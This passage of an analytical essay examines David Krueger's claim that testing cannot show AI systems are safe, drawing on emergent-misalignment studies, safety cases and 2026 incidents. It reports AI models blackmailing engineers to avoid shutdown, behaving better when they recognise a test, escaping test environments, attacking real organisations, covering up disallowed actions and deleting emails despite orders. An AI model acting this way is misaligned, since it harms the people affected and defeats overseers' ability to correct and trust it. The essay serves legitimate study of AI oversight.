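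Models trained on secure code did not behave like this. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent the training examples seem to show. They also found more misalignment when a question was formatted like the training data. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when asked to respond in the form of Python code.

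Betley and colleagues consider this different from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behavior is scattered and serves no evident goal. The result surprised even researchers in the field, so it is better evidence for Krueger's wider premise that nobody understands generalization well enough to predict it.

Later studies have made emergent misalignment somewhat more predictable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code lowered its score on an alignment benchmark by 13.4 percentage points. Among open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, susceptibility depended on size and initial alignment, and models that started out better aligned lost more (a correlation of −0.60). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment in all four model families tested. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff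 and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterward. This is the kind of knowledge Krueger says is missing, though it came only after emergent misalignment had surprised researchers, and it covers only one kind of training.

### Alignment training that carried over

Good behavior can generalize too. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.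 The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
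| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is notable because in its examples a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent when the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

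In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests was less successful than the table suggests, because it did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The model that learned from giving advice did best on an audit of overall misaligned behavior.

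These results are evidence against the view that alignment training only teaches a model to pass tests that resemble the training. They are weaker evidence that developers can predict what training will teach. Kutasov and colleagues found the good recipes by trying many datasets, and they write that they do not fully understand why several of the recipes work, which limits their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings.

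OpenAI got weaker results with a related method. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different documents and models, so both results can be right, but a developer could not tell from them whether a third combination would work.

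In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had shown notable unwanted behavior, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside the models, has put significant effort into finding the causes of such incidents. Lindsey also wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs this work to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment, which suggests that its developers cannot yet predict this well by other means.

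### Many bad solutions, but does training find them?

A common argument for expecting misaligned AI is that many goals besides the one its designers intended would also produce good behavior in training, so training will probably produce a wrong one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize.

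Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that answers those 992 correctly gets most of the others wrong, yet networks trained on this task do generalize. Belrose and Pope also cite Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new examples. These networks often had parameters similar to those that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible solutions cannot be used to infer what training is likely to produce.

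One reader of the essay pointed out that CoinRun gives them some support. Countless strange goals would fit the training data even with randomly placed coins in 2 percent of levels, but the agent learned to go to the coin. Developers apparently have to rule out only the few alternatives that a network learns easily.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that a proper count gives more weight to simple solutions, because more settings of a network's parameters produce them. By that count, networks should learn addition. But the simplest goal that fits the data need not be the intended one, and in CoinRun it apparently wasn't. Byrnes added that a sufficiently capable system could do well in training with almost any goal, by giving the answers its trainers wanted until it no longer had to. He did not think the CoinRun agents were anywhere near capable of this.

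Belrose and Pope are right about the simple counting argument, but Krueger's argument about assurance does not depend on it. His argument requires only that such solutions exist, as Goldstein's networks confirm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise say that their result on ordinary training concerns the possibility of goal misgeneralization, and they do not model which solutions training tends to produce. Belrose and Pope's objection counts mainly against an argument that AI systems *will* fail.

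It does somewhat weaken the claim that good results are weak grounds for trust. Belrose and Pope cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found across many tasks that performance in training predicts performance at test very well, even when the test data look fairly different. That regularity is evidence even if nobody can explain it, and it may be enough to justify trusting a farm camera. It would not have helped with CoinRun, where the agent scored very well in training and nobody could have told from its score that it would ignore the coin.

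The objection also affects how much caution is justified. Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously start "scheming", or pretending to be aligned while planning to gain power, at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. If they are right, delaying advanced systems has less benefit. But their estimate does not cover systems that pursue a wrong goal without pretense, as the CoinRun agent did. They also list as a major open question which patterns in a system's training data will influence it more in different unfamiliar situations. A developer would need the answer to predict what a trained system will do in those situations.

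## Why Krueger holds that tests cannot show an AI system to be safe, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023 Krueger told an interviewer that alignment methods would keep improving but would not make AI existentially safe, meaning safe enough not to threaten humanity's survival. He said "the bar seems really, really high" for that. He also expected developers to keep trading safety for performance in building and releasing systems, however good the methods became. He therefore thought people would need to agree not to build or deploy some systems.

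*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 problems that make it hard to show that a language model is safe or aligned, and poses more than 200 research questions about them. Seven of the problems concern scientific understanding, six concern methods of development and deployment, and five concern social issues, such as whose values a model should follow. Krueger is the last of the paper's 42 authors and had an advisory role.

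Language models have no theory comparable to the physics behind bridges, so the case for their safety has to rest mostly on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). The paper says that evaluations alone "may be insufficient", and three of the 18 problems explain why.

### Capabilities, fine-tuning and evaluations

A developer needs to know a model's capabilities to judge how much harm it could do. An exam can sample just a few of a person's abilities because people's abilities are related in familiar ways, but a model's abilities can have a different "shape". For example, GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, and few examiners would think to check both.

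A low score is also ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, or it may have it but not use it, for instance because safety training has suppressed it. Testers can sometimes bring out a hidden ability with a better prompt or some fine-tuning, but failing to find one does not show that the model lacks it.

Anwar and colleagues suggest making claims about capabilities more exact. One form is

f|_A ≈ g

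which means that the model f performs the task g reliably on a stated set of inputs A. Testing covers only a sample of A. To cover the rest, a developer needs some theory, such as a proof that small changes to an input cannot change the output much. Inputs outside A need a separate argument, as the cow detector did once it left the pasture.

Fine-tuning is the main way developers make models safer, and its effects are hard to predict. Developers do most of it in English, and the effects usually carry over to other languages, but they have failed to carry over to less common languages and to text in base64, a simple encoding. Clymer and colleagues, whom the paper cites, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. High accuracy on data like the training data did not predict good generalization to new kinds of data. Adding a few examples of the new kind was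 not enough to produce it either, though it had been in CoinRun. Developers can also train away only the dangerous capabilities they know about.

Evaluations can make a model look worse or better than it is. GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.9 to 84.3 percent when researchers used special prompts and let it run code, so the plainer test had greatly underestimated its ability. GPT-4 also did better on more popular online programming problems, but only if they were published before its training data ended, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers. Developers also train models to do well on well-known tests. ChatGPT showed little stereotyping in simple tests but a great deal when researchers asked it to play a character.

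These figures describe models that developers have long since replaced, but good scores are still hard to interpret, at least for alignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

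### What a clean record can establish

In *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentary for Fortune, Krueger (2026) himself makes a stronger claim than the paper's. He writes that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", and that no amount of investment should be expected to change this in the foreseeable future.

Tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. These runs show that the model can behave this way, at least without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.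 If the institute had stopped after five runs, it would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing no such actions, assuming the same failure rate.

Safety is harder to establish, as an invented example (not Krueger's) makes clear. A developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the system's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.03 percent, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. That still allows 300 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

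With enough computing power, a developer might manage that. But the limit holds only if use resembles the tests. Suppose that 1 percent of uses are of a kind the tests never included, and that the system fails in a share q of those. Its overall failure rate is then

0.99p + 0.01q

The clean record puts no limit on q. If the system always fails in the new situations, a million uses will bring at least 10,000 failures, yet the test results will have been the same. Running more tests of the old kind lowers only the limit on p.

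The 0.03 percent is an upper bound, and the true rate could be zero. For many products, even 300 failures in a million would be acceptable. Krueger's claim matters most for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Behavior that tests may not bring out

In another 2026 post, Krueger describes two ways a system could turn against people without having planned to. It might think for longer in use than it did in testing and conclude that obeying people isn't the best way to realize its values. He compares this to a busy person who finally has time to reflect, and then quits their job and gets a divorce. Or the system might meet a situation unlike any before and act in a way that nothing in its earlier behavior suggested.

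This is different from scheming, because during the tests there would be no plot to discover. It could also affect many copies of a system at once, if one copy passed its conclusion to the others or all of them reacted to the same news event. A failure rate per million uses would then be a poor measure of risk, since the failures would not be independent. Krueger argues for this possibility mostly by analogy with people. Testers can let a system think for longer, but they can't test its response to every event that might happen after its release.

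There is better evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In one version of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether its situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1 percent of the runs it concluded were real and 6.5 percent of those it concluded were tests. At those rates, a model that recognized nine out of ten tests would misbehave in about 11 percent of all tests, and nearly five times as often in real situations that it recognized as real.

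The researchers did not control what the model concluded, so its conclusion may not have caused the difference. The reasoning that led it to call a scenario real could also have made blackmail more likely. A model's behavior also may not depend on what it writes about its situation. Still, when a model rarely misbehaves in a test, the tester has to ask how much of that is due to good values and how much to the model recognizing the test.

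A model can also do harm by mistaking a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

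### Who has to prove it

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger calls assurance a separate problem from alignment, and potentially a much harder one. His thesis made a similar point. He complains that researchers blur the two when they call a model "aligned", by which he thinks they mean only that "it seems that way to them". He argues that people should not believe such claims without strong justification, which he thinks developers cannot provide.

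He applied this to a case in the summer of 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible and had left the environment where it was testing them, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. In *…but have the weights left the server?*, Krueger demanded that OpenAI show that no model had copied its weights (the values that make up a trained network) to a computer elsewhere. He did not think such copying was likely, but he noted that other safety-critical industries require failure rates like one in a million, along with rigorous arguments that their products meet them. AI companies can't supply such arguments in full generality, he wrote, "so they shouldn't be building these AI systems at all."

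Some readers of the post objected that there was no evidence of a theft of the weights. Developers usually keep weights on separate, better-guarded machines than the ones where a model carries out its actions, so leaving a test environment is much easier than taking the weights along. Krueger replied that these readers were missing his point, which did not depend on how likely a theft was: "The onus should be on them to build and present such a case."

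The readers' argument is a good reason to think that no copy got out. OpenAI could also make this kind of argument itself, with evidence about how its machines were set up, which outsiders could only guess at. Another reader saw a gap in the demand, since a model might use stolen credentials to keep running on OpenAI's own servers. Proof that the weights had stayed where they were would therefore not show that the model was under control.

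### Medicines and survivable failures

Tests might be enough to show that an AI system is safe even if nobody fully understands how it works, because people already accept similar evidence for medicines. Regulators approve medicines based on clinical trials, and doctors used general anesthetics for generations without a settled theory of how they work.

The comparison with medicines counts against the broadest reading of Krueger's claim. Tests can justify trust when later use is close enough to the test conditions. A regulator approves a medicine for a certain condition at a certain dose, and future patients have largely the same biology as those in the trial. The approval is a claim about a stated set of inputs, which is the kind of claim Anwar and colleagues recommend. A developer could make a similar claim about an AI system that only reads X-rays, but it is much harder to make one about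 a general-purpose agent that people can ask to do almost anything on a computer. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave better during it, which a medicine can't do, and doctors can stop prescribing a medicine that turns out to be harmful.

This last point suggests another objection, that developers can release systems, watch for failures and fix them. Dean Ball of OpenAI took roughly this view after the company disclosed some of its alignment problems, recommending "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency". Experience in use does provide evidence unavailable from tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident.

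For this to work, someone has to notice the failures. According to Krueger, OpenAI did not notice for days that its models had got out. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the four described above, but missed a set that contained one of them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The incident it had missed was from January 2026 and came to light only in August.

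Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026) that iterative development can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that those who keep patching individual symptoms are "sitting on a time bomb". Anthropic's direct training against blackmail, whose effects did not carry over to separate audits, somewhat resembled this kind of patching.

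The failures must also be survivable, as all those described so far were. Krueger fears one that is not, and if he is right that many copies could fail at once, smaller failures might not come first. The record so far cannot settle whether he is right, because people would see only survivable failures either way until an unsurvivable one happened.

### Safety cases and METR's review

A developer can combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. This evidence can cover how the developer trained the system, what it can do and which safeguards surround it.

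The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. Three of its eight claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic supports the claim about pervasive misalignment with evidence from its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, its training of the current models, and an alignment assessment.

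Such a case can still hold if one of its parts is wrong. If a model is misaligned after all, it may be too weak to do much damage, or monitoring may catch it. How much this helps depends on whether the parts would fail together. Suppose each of three lines of evidence has a one in ten chance of being misleading. If they are independent, all three will be misleading one time in a thousand, but if they share a single weakness, all three could be misleading one time in ten. A model that recognized tests and hid both its goals and its abilities would create such a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its argument, that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

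METR reviewed this case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

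The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Independent reviewers studied a long and detailed safety case from a leading developer and did not come away with justified confidence that the models were aligned, which supports Krueger on the point he cares about most. They could still judge the risk to be low, so people can have grounds for trusting a model in use without assurance about its goals. But limited capability is a temporary reason for trust. Developers are working to make models more capable, and trusting each more capable model will require either a new reason or much better evidence about its goals.

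### From missing assurance to a halt

Krueger concludes in Fortune that the world needs "a global shutdown of advanced AI development". He thinks governments could achieve this by controlling or eliminating the advanced computer chips that AI development requires. The argument for this policy needs several premises beyond the claim that tests cannot show a system to be safe.

One of Krueger's claims is that continued AI development is likely enough to end in catastrophe, and he cites three incidents from early 2026 as evidence. One AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta despite repeated orders to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. "Three in three weeks is a pattern," he writes. The incidents show that agents sometimes disobey, but the damage was small, and it is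 hard to judge from three cases how often this happens without knowing how many agents were running. The later break-ins at real organizations are more serious evidence. Predicting human extinction from them still requires an argument about what much more capable systems would do.

Another premise is that measures narrower than a complete halt would not be enough. If the risk is low today mainly because capabilities are limited, governments might keep it low by capping capabilities and letting developers continue below the cap. It would be hard to know where to set the cap, because tests can underestimate what a model can do. But a cap with a wide margin would restrict development less than a complete halt.

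A halt must also be enforceable. Krueger says it is possible "if we act decisively", but his article does not explain how governments would agree on it, detect secret projects or deal with chips that people already own. If only the more cautious countries or companies stopped, the others would take the lead. His demand that Anthropic commit to stopping if others do partly answers this, since no company would have to stop alone.

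Finally, the benefits of a halt have to outweigh its drawbacks, and Krueger's pessimism increases both. If no foreseeable research will make assurance possible, continuing is more dangerous, but a halt would also have no foreseeable end, and people would go on forgoing the benefits that he acknowledged in his thesis. He bases his forecast on the fact that more than a decade of research and thousands of papers have not explained how these systems work. That is a reason to doubt that a solution is near, but it is weak evidence that no amount of investment could produce one.

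Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training to improve safety, and that several researchers and industry leaders want to slow AI development soon. A slowdown is easier to justify than a halt if developers can use the extra time to learn how to show that their systems are safe. Krueger does not expect them to learn this in the foreseeable future.
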